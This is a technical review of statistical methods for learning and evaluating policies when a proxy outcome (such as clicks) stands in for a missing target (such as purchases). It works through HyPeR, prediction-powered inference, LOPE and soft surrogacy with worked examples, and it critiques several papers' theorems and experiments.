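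The theorem covers only the three-state problem, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real settings. They also note that rewarding progress is not always harmful, pointing to a 1999 construction that adds rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policies are best. In its simplest form, it adds reward for each gain in a measure of progress and subtracts the same amount for each loss, so waiting on the ladder would earn no reward.

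## Predicting missing targets from the proxy and correcting the prediction

The shop can also use clicks to predict the purchases it did not see. From the 200 visits with known purchase outcomes, it learns how often visitors who click go on to buy. It uses this to predict purchases for all 1,000 visits, then uses the 200 known outcomes again to estimate the average prediction error and remove it. The corrected estimator uses every click and is still right on average in both CLICKBAIT and ALIGNED. But the clicks help much less than they do when the shop simply trusts them in ALIGNED.

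### A gradient with three terms

Takehi and colleagues build this correction into the policy gradient. They fit two prediction models to the records with a known target. One is the model $\hat q(x,a)$ from the doubly robust estimator, which uses only the context and the action. The other, $\hat q(x,a,s)$, also uses the proxy. The estimated gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\hat V_r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat q(x_i,a)\,g_\theta(x_i,a)\big]}_{\text{model average}}+\underbrace{w_i\,g_i\big(\hat q(x_i,a_i,s_i)-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)}_{\text{proxy update}}+\underbrace{\frac{o_i}{p(x_i)}\,w_i\,g_i\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i,s_i)\big)}_{\text{residual correction}}\Big\}.$$

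This is HyPeR with $\gamma=0$, meaning that the proxy's own gradient gets no weight.

The model average needs only the context, so every record contributes to it. The proxy update also uses every record, and measures how much the proxy changes the prediction for the logged action. In CLICKBAIT, an accurate model predicts 0.10 purchases from a visitor who sees A. A click raises the prediction by 0.10 to 0.20, and the absence of a click lowers it by 0.10 to 0. The residual correction uses only the records with a known target. If a visitor clicked on A and bought, the residual is 0.80, and the shop multiplies it by 5 because it knows only a fifth of the outcomes.

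### Why errors in the prediction cancel

Write $q(x,a,s)=\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a,s]$ for the quantity that $\hat q(x,a,s)$ tries to predict. Fix a context and a logged action, and average over everything else. If the chance of seeing the target depends only on the context, $o/p$ averages to 1, and the residual correction averages to

$$w\,g\,\big\{q(x,a)-\mathbb{E}[\hat q(x,a,s)\mid x,a]\big\}.$$

The proxy update averages to

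$$w\,g\,\big\{\mathbb{E}[\hat q(x,a,s)\mid x,a]-\hat q(x,a)\big\}.$$

The average proxy-based prediction appears once with each sign, so it cancels whatever its value. That leaves $w\,g\,\{q(x,a)-\hat q(x,a)\}$. Averaging over the logging policy's actions gives $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[(q-\hat q)\,g_\theta]$, and adding the model average cancels the $\hat q(x,a)$ term, leaving the true gradient, $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[q\,g_\theta]$.

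This is Takehi and colleagues' Theorem 1. Their proof uses the prediction at the average value of the proxy, which equals the average prediction only if the model is linear in the proxy, but the theorem doesn't depend on that step.

This numerical example uses a deliberately bad model to show the cancellation. Suppose the shop ignores the advert when it predicts purchases, as the pooled index in CLICKBAIT did, and counts each click as 0.267 of a purchase. Suppose also that $\hat q(x,a)$ is 0.12 for both adverts. The table gives the average of each term under the starting policy.

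| Term | Advert A | Advert B | Contribution to the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model average | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0 |
| Proxy update | +0.013 | −0.013 | −0.0067 |
| Residual correction | −0.033 | +0.033 | +0.0167 |
| Sum | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.0100 |

The clicks push the policy towards A, and the known purchases push it back by more than enough.

The estimator needs the same conditions as r-DR: full support, known logging probabilities, and a correct observation probability that depends only on the context. The shop also has to fit the prediction models on different records from the ones it applies them to. Otherwise a flexible model can memorise the 200 known outcomes. Its residuals on those records would then be close to zero, leaving almost no correction for its errors on the other 800. The usual solution is cross-fitting, in which the shop splits the log into parts, applies a model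 to each part that was fitted on the others, and averages the results.

The method does not require surrogacy. It allows the action to affect the target in ways that the proxy misses, because $\hat q(x,a,s)$ takes the action as an input and the residuals correct its errors.

### How much variance the proxy removes

Takehi and colleagues' Theorem 2 compares the variance of this estimator with that of r-DR, which uses the target alone. For one coordinate of the gradient, $n$ times the reduction in variance is

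$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)}\,w^2g^2\Big\{\big(q(x,a,s)-\hat q(x,a)\big)^2-\big(q(x,a,s)-\hat q(x,a,s)\big)^2\Big\}\Big],$$

where the average is over logged contexts, actions and proxies. The corrected estimator has the lower variance when the prediction that uses the proxy is closer to $q(x,a,s)$ than the prediction that doesn't. The factor $(1-p)/p$ is 4 when the shop sees a fifth of the targets, 49 when it sees 2%, and zero when it sees them all. A reduction is likely but not certain, since a model with an extra input and few targets to learn from can overfit and predict worse. In the simulations of Takehi and colleagues, the corrected estimator outperformed r-DR at every observation probability they tried.

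The theorem's proof uses a different version of r-DR from the one the paper defines. The definition multiplies the whole expression by $o/p$, including the model average, whereas the proof multiplies only the residual by $o/p$ and computes the model average on every record. Write $M(x)$ for the model average in context $x$. If $\hat q(x,a)$ is accurate, $n$ times the variance is larger by $\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1-p}{p}M(x)^2\big]$ for the defined version than for the proof's version, so the theorem understates the improvement over the defined version. If the model is badly wrong, the defined version can have the lower variance. In the two-advert case $M$ is only 0.01, and the discrepancy is about 0.3% of the variance. It can be larger when the best advert differs between contexts, because $M(x)$ can then be large in each context even if its average is near zero.

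### The best precision any estimator can reach

Theorem 2 compares two particular estimators, so it leaves open whether some cleverer use of the clicks would do better. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, answer this for the difference in average target between two actions. They derive the efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples, with and without a proxy. With $p(x,a)$ for the chance of seeing the target, the two bounds differ by

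$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\frac{1}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\frac{1-p(x,a)}{p(x,a)}\operatorname{Var}\big(q(x,a,s)\mid x,a\big)\Big].$$

The variance in this formula is the part of the target's variation that the proxy explains and the context and action do not. Theorem 2 also reduces to it when both prediction models are exact, because the second square is then zero and the first averages to $\operatorname{Var}(q(x,a,s)\mid x,a)$. The estimator that reaches the bound has the same three terms as HyPeR with $\gamma=0$, so under these assumptions no other method can gain more accuracy from the clicks in a large log.

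The gap between the bound with a proxy and the bound for a complete log has the same form, with $\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x,a,s)$ in place of the explained variance. This term measures the variation in the target that remains once the proxy is known, which only more target observations can resolve. Kallus and Mao also consider a log that records the proxy only where it records the target. The proxy then gives no improvement, because it adds no information about a target that is already known. Clicks help the shop because it has them for the 800 visits with no recorded purchase outcome.

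Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards*, obtain the same quantity for the value of a policy that chooses between two actions. Their Proposition 6.2 measures the reduction in the bound by the squared difference between predictions of the long-term outcome made with and without the short-term outcome, multiplied by the same $(1-p)/p$. The reduction is zero if the short-term outcome does not help predict the long-term one.

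### A rule based on R²

These formulas simplify when $p$ is constant and the predictions are accurate. Take one action in one context, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the target. Let $R^2$ be the share of that variance that the proxy explains, $\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[r\mid s])/\sigma^2$. To estimate the action's average target, each record contributes its prediction, plus $o/p$ times its residual. The prediction has variance $R^2\sigma^2$, and the residual part has variance $(1-R^2)\sigma^2/p$. The two parts are uncorrelated, so the total is

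$$R^2\sigma^2+\frac{(1-R^2)\,\sigma^2}{p}=\frac{\sigma^2}{p}\big[1-(1-p)R^2\big].$$

Target-only learning has variance $\sigma^2/p$, so using the proxy multiplies the variance by $1-(1-p)R^2$. The variance falls to $\sigma^2$, its value with every target known, when $R^2=1$ and stays at $\sigma^2/p$ when $R^2=0$.

In CLICKBAIT, clicks explain 0.01 of the 0.09 variance in purchases of A ($R^2=0.11$) and 0.029 of the 0.120 variance in purchases of B ($R^2=0.24$). For both adverts together, clicks explain 19% of the variance. With $p=0.2$, the variance of the estimated difference in purchase rates falls by $0.8\times0.19$, or about 15%. The standard error falls from 0.046 to 0.042, and the shop picks B about 83% of the time instead of 81%.

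The corrected estimate of an advert's purchase rate amounts to its click rate times its purchases per click. The shop knows A's click rate accurately from 500 visits, but it estimates purchases per click from about 50 visitors who clicked and whose outcomes it knows. Almost all the noise comes from those 50, so the improvement is small. The 1,000 clicks improve the estimate about as much as 35 additional purchase outcomes would.

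| Data the shop uses | Picks B, CLICKBAIT | Picks B, ALIGNED |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 purchase outcomes | 81% | 81% |
| 200 purchase outcomes and 1,000 clicks, corrected | 83% | 83% |
| 1,000 purchase outcomes | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 clicks alone | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The correction helps slightly less in ALIGNED, where it lowers the variance by 13%, even though the clicks there rank the adverts correctly. The rule depends on how well a click predicts a purchase among visitors who saw the same advert, not on whether the advert with more clicks also sells more. An estimator that has to be right in both cases can't use the agreement between clicks and sales in ALIGNED.

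Collecting more clicks would hardly help. If the shop had unlimited click records but still only 200 purchase outcomes, $p$ would approach zero and the factor would approach $1-R^2$, or 0.81. The shop would still pick B only about 83% of the time. Kallus and Mao prove more generally that when records without a target vastly outnumber those with one, the precision depends on the number of known targets and not on the total size of the log. To pick B 90% of the time with 200 known outcomes out of 1,000, the shop would need a proxy that explained about 67% of the variance in purchases.

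### When the proxy affects which targets are seen

Wu and colleagues argue that the probability of seeing a target often depends on more than the context, because people are more likely to drop out when their short-term results are poor. Like Kallus and Mao, they allow this probability to depend on the context, action and proxy, as long as it is above zero for every combination.

If the true probability is $p^*(x,a,s)$ and the analyst uses $p(x)$, the corrected gradient has bias

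$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[g_\theta(x,a)\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\Big(\frac{p^*(x,a,s)}{p(x)}-1\Big)\big(q(x,a,s)-\hat q(x,a,s)\big)\,\Big|\,x,a\Big]\Big].$$

The error in the observation probability multiplies the error in the prediction. If either is zero everywhere, the bias is zero.

Both errors can be large when the shop sees purchases only after a click. In CLICKBAIT, 45% of all visits lead to a click, so a model based on context alone gives $p=0.45$. Purchase outcomes are recorded only for visits with a click, so a regression on them can't learn what happens without one. It may simply predict 0.20 purchases for every visitor who saw A and 0.35 for everyone who saw B. The residuals average zero among the visitors who clicked, so the correction leaves these predictions unchanged on average, and the shop mistakes purchases per click for purchases per visit. The method still ranks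 B above A, but it can misrank other adverts. Suppose 20% of visitors click on a third advert and 30% of those buy. Its purchase rate is 0.06 per visit, but the method would estimate 0.30 and prefer it to A.

Reweighting can't solve this, so the shop has to set the prediction to zero for visitors who did not click. If its predictions for those who did are also accurate for each advert, the bias disappears, even with $p=0.45$. If it instead uses the pooled figure of 0.267 purchases per click for both adverts, it also needs the right probability, which is 1 because every visitor who clicked has a known outcome. Dividing the residuals by 0.45 gives them a weight of 2.2 instead of 1, and the estimates become 0.06 for A and 0.18 for B.

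The correction is more reliable when the analyst decides which targets to measure. Kallus and Mao give the example of a smoking study in which researchers ask everyone whether they smoke, then test the saliva of a subsample for a chemical trace of nicotine. The researchers might test a larger share of those who say they don't smoke, expecting more false answers from them. The observation probability then depends on the proxy, but the researchers know it because they chose it, so they can divide by the correct value.

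Wu and colleagues show that when analysts have to estimate these probabilities, the estimator tolerates some errors. Either the logging probability or the prediction without the proxy must be right, and either the observation probability or the prediction with the proxy must be right. They call this property quadruple robustness because four combinations meet these conditions. Kallus and Mao have a similar result for large samples.

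Wu and colleagues define the prediction without the proxy as the average target among records where the target is known. If the shop learned the outcomes of 40% of visitors who clicked and 10% of those who didn't, that average would be 0.16 for A, while the true purchase rate is 0.10. This error would make the estimate wrong in two of the four combinations, where the estimator relies on this prediction because its logging probabilities are wrong. Averaging $\hat q(x,a,s)$ over the proxies of all of A's records avoids the problem. The problem also doesn't arise if the shop stored its logging probabilities.

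Wu and colleagues tested their method on JOBS, a dataset of 2,570 people, 237 of whom received job training, and on PRODUCT, which they built from the short-video log KuaiRec. They simulated both the short-term and long-term outcomes in JOBS. In PRODUCT, the short-term outcome is real (whether someone watched for more than twice the video's length), but the long-term outcome is simulated. The policies maximised an equal mix of the two outcomes. On JOBS, the total reward averaged over 50 trials was 2,895 with the corrected estimator, 2,809 with importance weighting and 2,662 with a regression that used the short-term outcome. Wu and colleagues report that the corrected estimator also performed best on PRODUCT.

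The evidence from JOBS is weaker than it looks from those figures. A direct method that ignores the short-term outcome when it predicts the long-term one has a reported reward of only 2,070, but its long-term reward seems to leave out a constant that the other methods' figures include. That constant is the reward from training nobody, about 1,168. The direct method did better than the corrected estimator on two measures that do not depend on the constant. It improved on training nobody by 666, compared with 418 for the corrected estimator, and its policy was closer to the best one.

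The main comparison also hid only 10% of long-term outcomes. By the $R^2$ rule, even a perfect proxy could lower the variance by at most 10%. In JOBS, the researchers hid the outcomes of the people with the highest scores on a sum of their characteristics and short-term outcome. Those people had no chance of an observed target, which violates the paper's assumption. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much a proxy helps when most targets are missing.

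### A coefficient that changes only the variance

Statisticians use the same correction outside policy learning and call it prediction-powered inference. The analyst has a small set of records with known outcomes and a large set with only a machine-learning model's predictions. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, show that these predictions play the same role as a proxy. When the analyst is estimating an average, the paper's variance formula reduces to the $R^2$ rule.

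A proxy can also make the estimate noisier. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, guard against this with a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. For an average target, the estimate is

$$\bar r_{\text{known}}+\lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{missing}}-\bar f_{\text{known}}\big),$$

where $\bar r_{\text{known}}$ is the average of the known targets, and the two $\bar f$ terms are the average predictions for records without and with a known target. If the targets are missing at random, both averages of $f$ have the same expected value, so the difference between them has mean zero. Multiplying it by any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased.

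Suppose the shop uses the click itself as the prediction, so that $f$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda=1$, the variance of the estimated difference between the adverts is 2.6 times as large as with purchases alone, and the shop picks B only 70% of the time. The estimate is still unbiased, but a click is a gross overestimate of a purchase, and the shop has added the noise in the clicks at full strength. The best coefficient is

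$$\lambda^*=(1-p)\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)},$$

which is 0.16 for A and 0.28 for B. With these values, the shop gets back the 15% reduction. If the proxy and the target moved in opposite directions, $\lambda^*$ would be negative and the proxy would still help.

In simulations with 10,000 predictions, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the tuned estimate was essentially never worse than ignoring the predictions or using them with $\lambda=1$, and was clearly better than both when the predictions were moderately noisy. The guarantee holds for large samples, but with about 10 known purchases of A, the shop's estimate of $\lambda^*$ would be rough. Estimating $\lambda^*$ from the same records can also introduce a small bias, which shrinks faster than the standard error as the log grows.

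Ji and colleagues go further and use a flexible model to learn the best prediction of the target from the proxy, a step they call recalibration. They then apply a tuned coefficient to the prediction so that, in large samples, a poor model is no worse than having no proxy. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) proposes learning the recalibration from related tasks. Similarly, a shop could use the rate of purchases per click from earlier campaigns. If that rate were wrong for the new adverts, the estimate would be less precise but still valid.

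People who evaluate language models have the same problem as the shop when they have many scores from an automated judge but few trusted labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that uncalibrated scores can reverse rankings and produce confidence intervals that almost never contain the true value. Its method calibrates the scores on a small labelled sample and provides a bias-corrected estimate.

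The same safeguard can be applied to the policy gradient by replacing $\hat q(x,a,s)$ in the three-term formula with $\lambda\,\hat q(x,a,s)+(1-\lambda)\,\hat q(x,a)$. This gives the full proxy-based estimator when $\lambda=1$ and the version of r-DR from the proof of Theorem 2 when $\lambda=0$. The gradient estimate is unbiased for every fixed $\lambda$.

HyPeR's mixing weight $\gamma$ can change the expected gradient, because it multiplies the proxy's own gradient rather than a difference with mean zero. In CLICKBAIT, the true gradient is 0.01 and the click gradient is $-0.025$. An equal mix of the two has an expected value of $-0.0075$, so the policy moves towards A on average, no matter how many records the shop collects. In ALIGNED, the same mix has an expected value of 0.0175 and moves the policy towards B with much less noise than the corrected estimator alone.

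## Reweighting logged records by the proxy instead of the action

The corrected estimator makes up for missing targets, but it keeps the ordinary importance weights, which are large for actions the old policy rarely chose. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri et al., 2024) uses the proxy to shrink these weights. Its method, LOPE, weights each record by how likely its proxy value is under the new policy relative to the old one, so the record of a visitor who clicked on A can help evaluate B.

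### The estimator

LOPE splits the expected target into two parts:

$$q(x,a,s)=u(x,s)+h(x,a,s).$$

The surrogate effect $u$ depends only on the context and the proxy, and the action effect $h$ is the rest of the expected target reward. This split requires no assumptions because $h$ can take any form. Surrogacy is the special case $h=0$. In CLICKBAIT, $u$ could be 0.20 purchases for a click and 0 otherwise, with $h$ adding 0.15 for a click on B.

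The estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat V_{\text{LOPE}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{w(x_i,s_i)\big(r_i-\hat h(x_i,a_i,s_i)\big)+\hat h(x_i,\pi)\Big\},\qquad w(x,s)=\frac{\pi(s\mid x)}{\pi_0(s\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(s\mid x)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)P(s\mid x,a)$ is the probability of seeing proxy value $s$ if the shop deployed $\pi$. Saito and colleagues call $w(x,s)$ the surrogate importance weight. The model $\hat h$ comes from a regression on the log, and $\hat h(x,\pi)$ is its average over the actions $\pi$ would choose and the proxy values that would follow. The first term subtracts the predicted action effect from each logged target and reweights the remainder. The second adds the predicted action effect under $\pi$.

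In CLICKBAIT, the log showed each advert half the time, and the new policy always shows B. Clicks occur on 45% of logged visits and would occur on 40% under the new policy, so each click gets a weight of $0.40/0.45=0.89$. An accurate $\hat h$ subtracts 0.15 from each click on B, which leaves a click on either advert worth 0.20 purchases. The first term averages $0.45\times0.89\times0.20=0.08$ and the second is $0.40\times0.15=0.06$, so the total is the correct 0.14.

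### Why the weights are less extreme

Modelling the full distribution of the proxy would be hard if the shop logged clicks, likes and visit lengths together. Bayes' rule gives an easier route:

$$w(x,s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0(a\mid x,s)}\big[w(x,a)\big].$$

The analyst trains a classifier to predict the logged action from the context and the proxy, then averages the ordinary weights over actions using the classifier's predicted probabilities.

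Suppose the shop showed B on 5% of visits and wants to evaluate always showing B, with the CLICKBAIT click rates.

| | Visitors who clicked | Visitors who did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the log | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Share of these who saw B | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary weight if they saw B | 20 | 20 |
| Ordinary weight if they saw A | 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate importance weight | 0.81 | 1.19 |

About 4% of the visitors who clicked have a weight of 20 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.81. LOPE gives that average to all of them. The variance of the weights falls from 19 to about 0.04. Saito and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 states the reduction in general:

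$$\operatorname{Var}[w(x,a)]-\operatorname{Var}[w(x,s)]=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;s\sim\pi_0(s\mid x)}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi_0(a\mid x,s)}\big(w(x,a)\big)\Big]\ge 0.$$

The reduction is large when records with the same proxy value come from actions with very different weights. If the proxy reveals the action, averaging leaves the weights unchanged. For example, a shop that logged visits to each advert's own landing page as a proxy would get the ordinary weights back for everyone who clicked. This makes proxies hard to choose, because a more detailed set makes surrogacy more plausible but also identifies the action more closely. Saito and colleagues leave how to summarise the proxies to future work.

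The same conditional average appears in an earlier method, *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), which weights each record by how much more likely its outcome is under the new policy than under the old one. This method needs no surrogacy assumption because its weights use the target itself, but the analyst has to estimate them from the noisy target. A later related method, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), deals with an old system that always showed the same ranking in a given context. Ordinary weights don't work on such a log, so the method bases its weights on users' clicks, which still vary.

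### When the estimate is unbiased

Theorem 3.1 in the LOPE paper offers two routes to an unbiased estimate. One is surrogacy. The other, which Saito and colleagues call conditional pairwise correctness, requires the model to be right about differences between actions:

$$\hat h(x,a,s)-\hat h(x,b,s)=q(x,a,s)-q(x,b,s)\quad\text{for all } x, a, b, s.$$

The model's estimate of how often people buy can be wrong, as long as the model correctly estimates how much more a click on B is worth than a click on A.

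Writing $\Delta=q-\hat h$ for the part of the target that the model leaves out, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;s\sim\pi(s\mid x)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0(a\mid x,s)}[\Delta(x,a,s)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(a\mid x,s)}[\Delta(x,a,s)]\Big].$$

The two averages cancel if $\Delta$ is the same for every action. Pairwise correctness guarantees this, but surrogacy doesn't, because a fitted $\hat h$ can include an effect of the action that doesn't exist. The proof of Theorem 3.1 doesn't account for this. Suppose 40% of visitors shown advert A click on it, 50% of those shown B do, and a quarter of clicks on either advert lead to a purchase. Surrogacy holds, and always showing B yields 0.125 purchases per visitor. If noise in the data leads the model to predict an extra 0.10 purchases per click on B, LOPE's estimate averages 0.147. So, contrary to Theorem 3.1, surrogacy is enough only when $\hat h$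 ignores the action, for example because the analyst sets $\hat h$ to zero.

CLICKBAIT with an even log and $\hat h=0$ satisfies neither condition. Every purchase follows a click, so every purchase gets a weight of 0.89 when the shop evaluates B and 1.11 when it evaluates A. A therefore gets the higher estimate whatever the purchase data contain. The estimates average 0.107 for B and 0.133 for A. This is the same wrong lead of 0.027 that the pooled surrogate index produced, and more records don't correct it. LOPE with $\hat h=0$ has the same expected value as a surrogate index fitted on the log. To put B ahead, the model has to capture more than 0.06 of the true 0.15 difference in purchases per click.

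Estimating that difference can bring back the noise that the smaller weights removed. If the shop showed B on 5% of 1,000 visits, it has 50 records of B and about 20 clicks on it. Suppose $\hat h$ is the average number of purchases for each combination of advert and click in the logged records. The residuals then average to zero within each combination, so the first term vanishes. LOPE's estimate becomes the purchase rate among B's 50 records, and the smaller weights have not reduced the noise. They help when the model can learn action effects from less data, for instance because similar adverts behave similarly. The variance theorems treat $\hat h$ as fixed, so they leave out this source of noise.

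### How the data differ from a log with missing targets

LOPE assumes that every historical record includes the target, but that no long-term outcomes have been observed under the new policy. The analyst may also have contexts and proxies from a short experiment with the new policy, and can use them to improve the weights. Takehi and colleagues instead consider a single log in which most records lack the target.

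The two methods therefore use the proxy to reduce different sources of noise. The corrected estimator gains nothing from the proxy when all targets are known, whereas LOPE can still gain if the new policy differs a lot from the old one. If the policies are identical, every surrogate importance weight is 1, so there is no variation in the weights for LOPE to reduce. The shop in the worked example could apply LOPE to its 200 visits with known purchase outcomes. It could estimate the weights from all 1,000 visits, since this requires only the advert and the click, but it would still have no purchase information from the other 800.

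### An error in the policy gradient

Saito and colleagues extend LOPE to policy learning by multiplying each reweighted residual by $g_\theta(x_i,a_i)$, the direction that makes the logged action more likely. The resulting estimator is biased even with surrogacy and $\hat h=0$, although they state that it is unbiased under the same conditions as before.

Take the case where a quarter of clicks on either advert lead to a purchase, and suppose the policy already shows B on 90% of visits. The true gradient is 0.00225, towards B. The printed formula averages $-0.042$, towards A. Followed to the end, it would settle at showing B on 56% of visits, which is B's share of the logged purchases, when the best policy always shows B. The formula pairs a weight that averages over all actions with the gradient direction of only the logged one. Differentiating the weight properly replaces the product $w(x,s)\,g_\theta(x,a)$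 with

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0(a\mid x,s)}\big[w(x,a)\,g_\theta(x,a)\big],$$

which gives the correct 0.00225.

### Simulations

The simulated data have 1,000 users and 30 actions. The expected target combines a part that depends on the short-term rewards and a part that depends directly on the action, weighted equally by default. The new policy picks the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. IPS and the doubly robust estimator used the exact importance weights, while LOPE used weights estimated from the historical and short-term data. The surrogate-only method is a surrogate index fitted on the historical data.

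The table gives LOPE's mean squared error divided by that of each alternative, from the complete results in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. A ratio below 1 means LOPE had the lower error.

| Setting | Surrogate-only | IPS | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 records | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 records | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Surrogacy holds | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Target depends only on the action effect | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
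| Low target noise (level 1) | 0.13 | 1.59 | 3.33 |
| High target noise (level 9) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With 200 records, LOPE's error is 36% lower than the doubly robust estimator's. With 1,000 records, its error is 71% lower than the surrogate-only method's, because the larger log reduces the noise in both methods but doesn't remove the surrogate-only method's bias.

In the noise rows, LOPE's advantage is clearest at intermediate levels, where neither trusting the proxy outright nor ignoring it works well. When the target is fairly clean, LOPE's error is more than three times the doubly robust estimator's, probably because an imperfect $\hat h$ and estimated weights introduce bias. The doubly robust estimator avoids that bias here because it has the exact weights. At the highest noise level, LOPE is much better than the doubly robust estimator but not detectably better than the surrogate-only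 method. LOPE also shows no clear gain over the surrogate-only method when the new policy picks a random action half the time and is barely better than the old one.

Saito and colleagues also measured how often each method picks the better of the old and new policies. At the highest noise level, LOPE was right about 85% of the time, compared with 79% for IPS and the doubly robust estimator. When the two policies' true values were 0.79 and 0.82, LOPE was right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the other two methods.

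In the policy learning experiments, which used only historical data, the LOPE gradient produced policies about 60% better than those from the doubly robust gradient with 500 records, and about 80% better at the highest noise level. The gap narrowed as the log grew. The error in the printed gradient makes these results harder to interpret. If the experiments used that formula, some of the advantage may come from keeping the policy close to logged actions that did well, rather than from an accurate, low-variance gradient. Staying close to those actions can be a sensible strategy when the data are very noisy.

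### The music-streaming test

The real-world evidence comes from a three-week experiment on a music streaming platform in May 2023 (four of the five researchers worked at Spotify). The platform randomly assigned about four million users to one of three policies for recommending playlists, albums and podcasts on the home page. The proxies were streams, clicks, likes and dislikes at the end of week 1, and the target was streams at the end of week 3. Saito and colleagues used each method to estimate each policy's week-3 value from a historical log and the week-1 data, then compared the estimates with the results of the full experiment.

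| Mean squared error (thousandths) | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate-only | 8.316 | 9.566 | 6.476 |
| IPS | 8.474 | 9.735 | 6.614 |
| Doubly robust | 8.051 | 9.411 | 6.343 |
| LOPE | 6.999 | 8.615 | 5.715 |

LOPE has the lowest error for all three policies, at 13.1%, 8.5% and 9.9% below the doubly robust estimator's. The paper reports these reductions as 9.2% to 15.0% because it divides by LOPE's error instead of the doubly robust error.

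The improvement is modest, and the table has no standard errors. This is also a fairly easy test of the proxy, since week-1 streams are an early measurement of the same quantity as the target. The paper does not report whether LOPE ranked the three policies correctly, and a lower mean squared error doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. In tests on a job-matching platform, *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets* (2025) found that its doubly robust-style estimators had lower mean squared errors than its weighting estimators but higher error rates.

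LOPE also assumes comparability, as the surrogate index does. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as two versions of one requirement. Surrogacy requires the link between short-term and long-term outcomes to be the same across treatments, while comparability requires it to be the same across datasets. LOPE relaxes only surrogacy. As an example of how comparability can fail, Saito and colleagues describe listeners who prefer different songs in different seasons.

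### Policies that keep acting after the trial ends

A treatment policy for a chronic illness makes a decision at every visit, so a short trial ends before the policy's full effects appear. The policy may also use a drug that no historical patient received. Ordinary importance weights are then useless, because the old policy had zero probability of choosing that drug. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) instead compares patients by their early medical course. The data include full histories under the old policy but only the first few steps under the new one.

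Nam and colleagues' soft surrogacy assumption is that patients with the same states and rewards over those first steps, written $\tau$, have the same expected future rewards under the old and new policies. They adapted it from *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues, 2021), which also combined long-term data on old treatments with short-term data on new ones. Ordinary surrogacy would require patients with the same $\tau$ to have the same expected future rewards under any policy, including one that stopped all treatment after day 5. Soft surrogacy allows a new drug to help more patients recover in the first five days, provided that those who recover do equally well afterward under either the old or the new policy.

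The assumption can fail when early gains wear off. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) cites evidence that frequent health reminders may raise physical activity for a while and later lower it, or cause people to drop out.

With $G$ for the total reward over the full course, the doubly robust version of the estimator is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}}\sum_{\text{old}}\hat w(\tau_i)\big(G_i-\hat f(\tau_i)\big)+\frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\sum_{\text{new}}\hat f(\tau_j).$$

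The regression $\hat f$ predicts $G$ from the early course, and $\hat w(\tau)$ estimates how much more likely that course is under the new policy than under the old one. The method requires that any early course that can occur under the new policy can also occur under the old one. If soft surrogacy holds, the bias is the average of $(\hat f-f)(1-\hat w/w)$ over new-policy patients, where $f$ and $w$ are the true values, so the bias is zero when either $\hat f$ or $\hat w$ is correct. If soft surrogacy fails, the method instead estimates the value of following the new policy for the first few steps and then returning to the old one.

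Nam and colleagues tested four variants, with or without the correction term and with or without weights in the regression. In a simulator of HIV treatment with 200 steps, the new policy replaced small drug doses with none. Its true value was 404.9, compared with 337.0 for the old policy. After 20 steps, the four variants had errors between 50.6 and 67.2, compared with 67.8 for an adapted version of LOPE. The paper labels these figures as mean squared errors, but they appear to be in units of reward, since an appendix formula for the same measure takes a square root.

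On that reading, the HIV results are much weaker than the paper's description of them as accurate. Assuming that the new policy was no better than the old one would give an error of 67.9. For each of the eight new policies in the appendix, the adapted LOPE's error is within about 0.1 of the error from that assumption. The weighted regression's errors are consistent with estimates between 349 and 352 for all eight policies, whose true values run from 342 to 420. These estimates correctly show that each new policy beats the old one, but they don't help to choose between the new policies.

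The results for sepsis are better. In that simulator, the new policy could give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, which the old policy never gave. The policy value rose by 0.172, from $-0.178$ to $-0.006$. The four variants had errors of 0.03 to 0.04 after 2 of 20 steps, compared with 0.02 from observing 500 patients for the full course.

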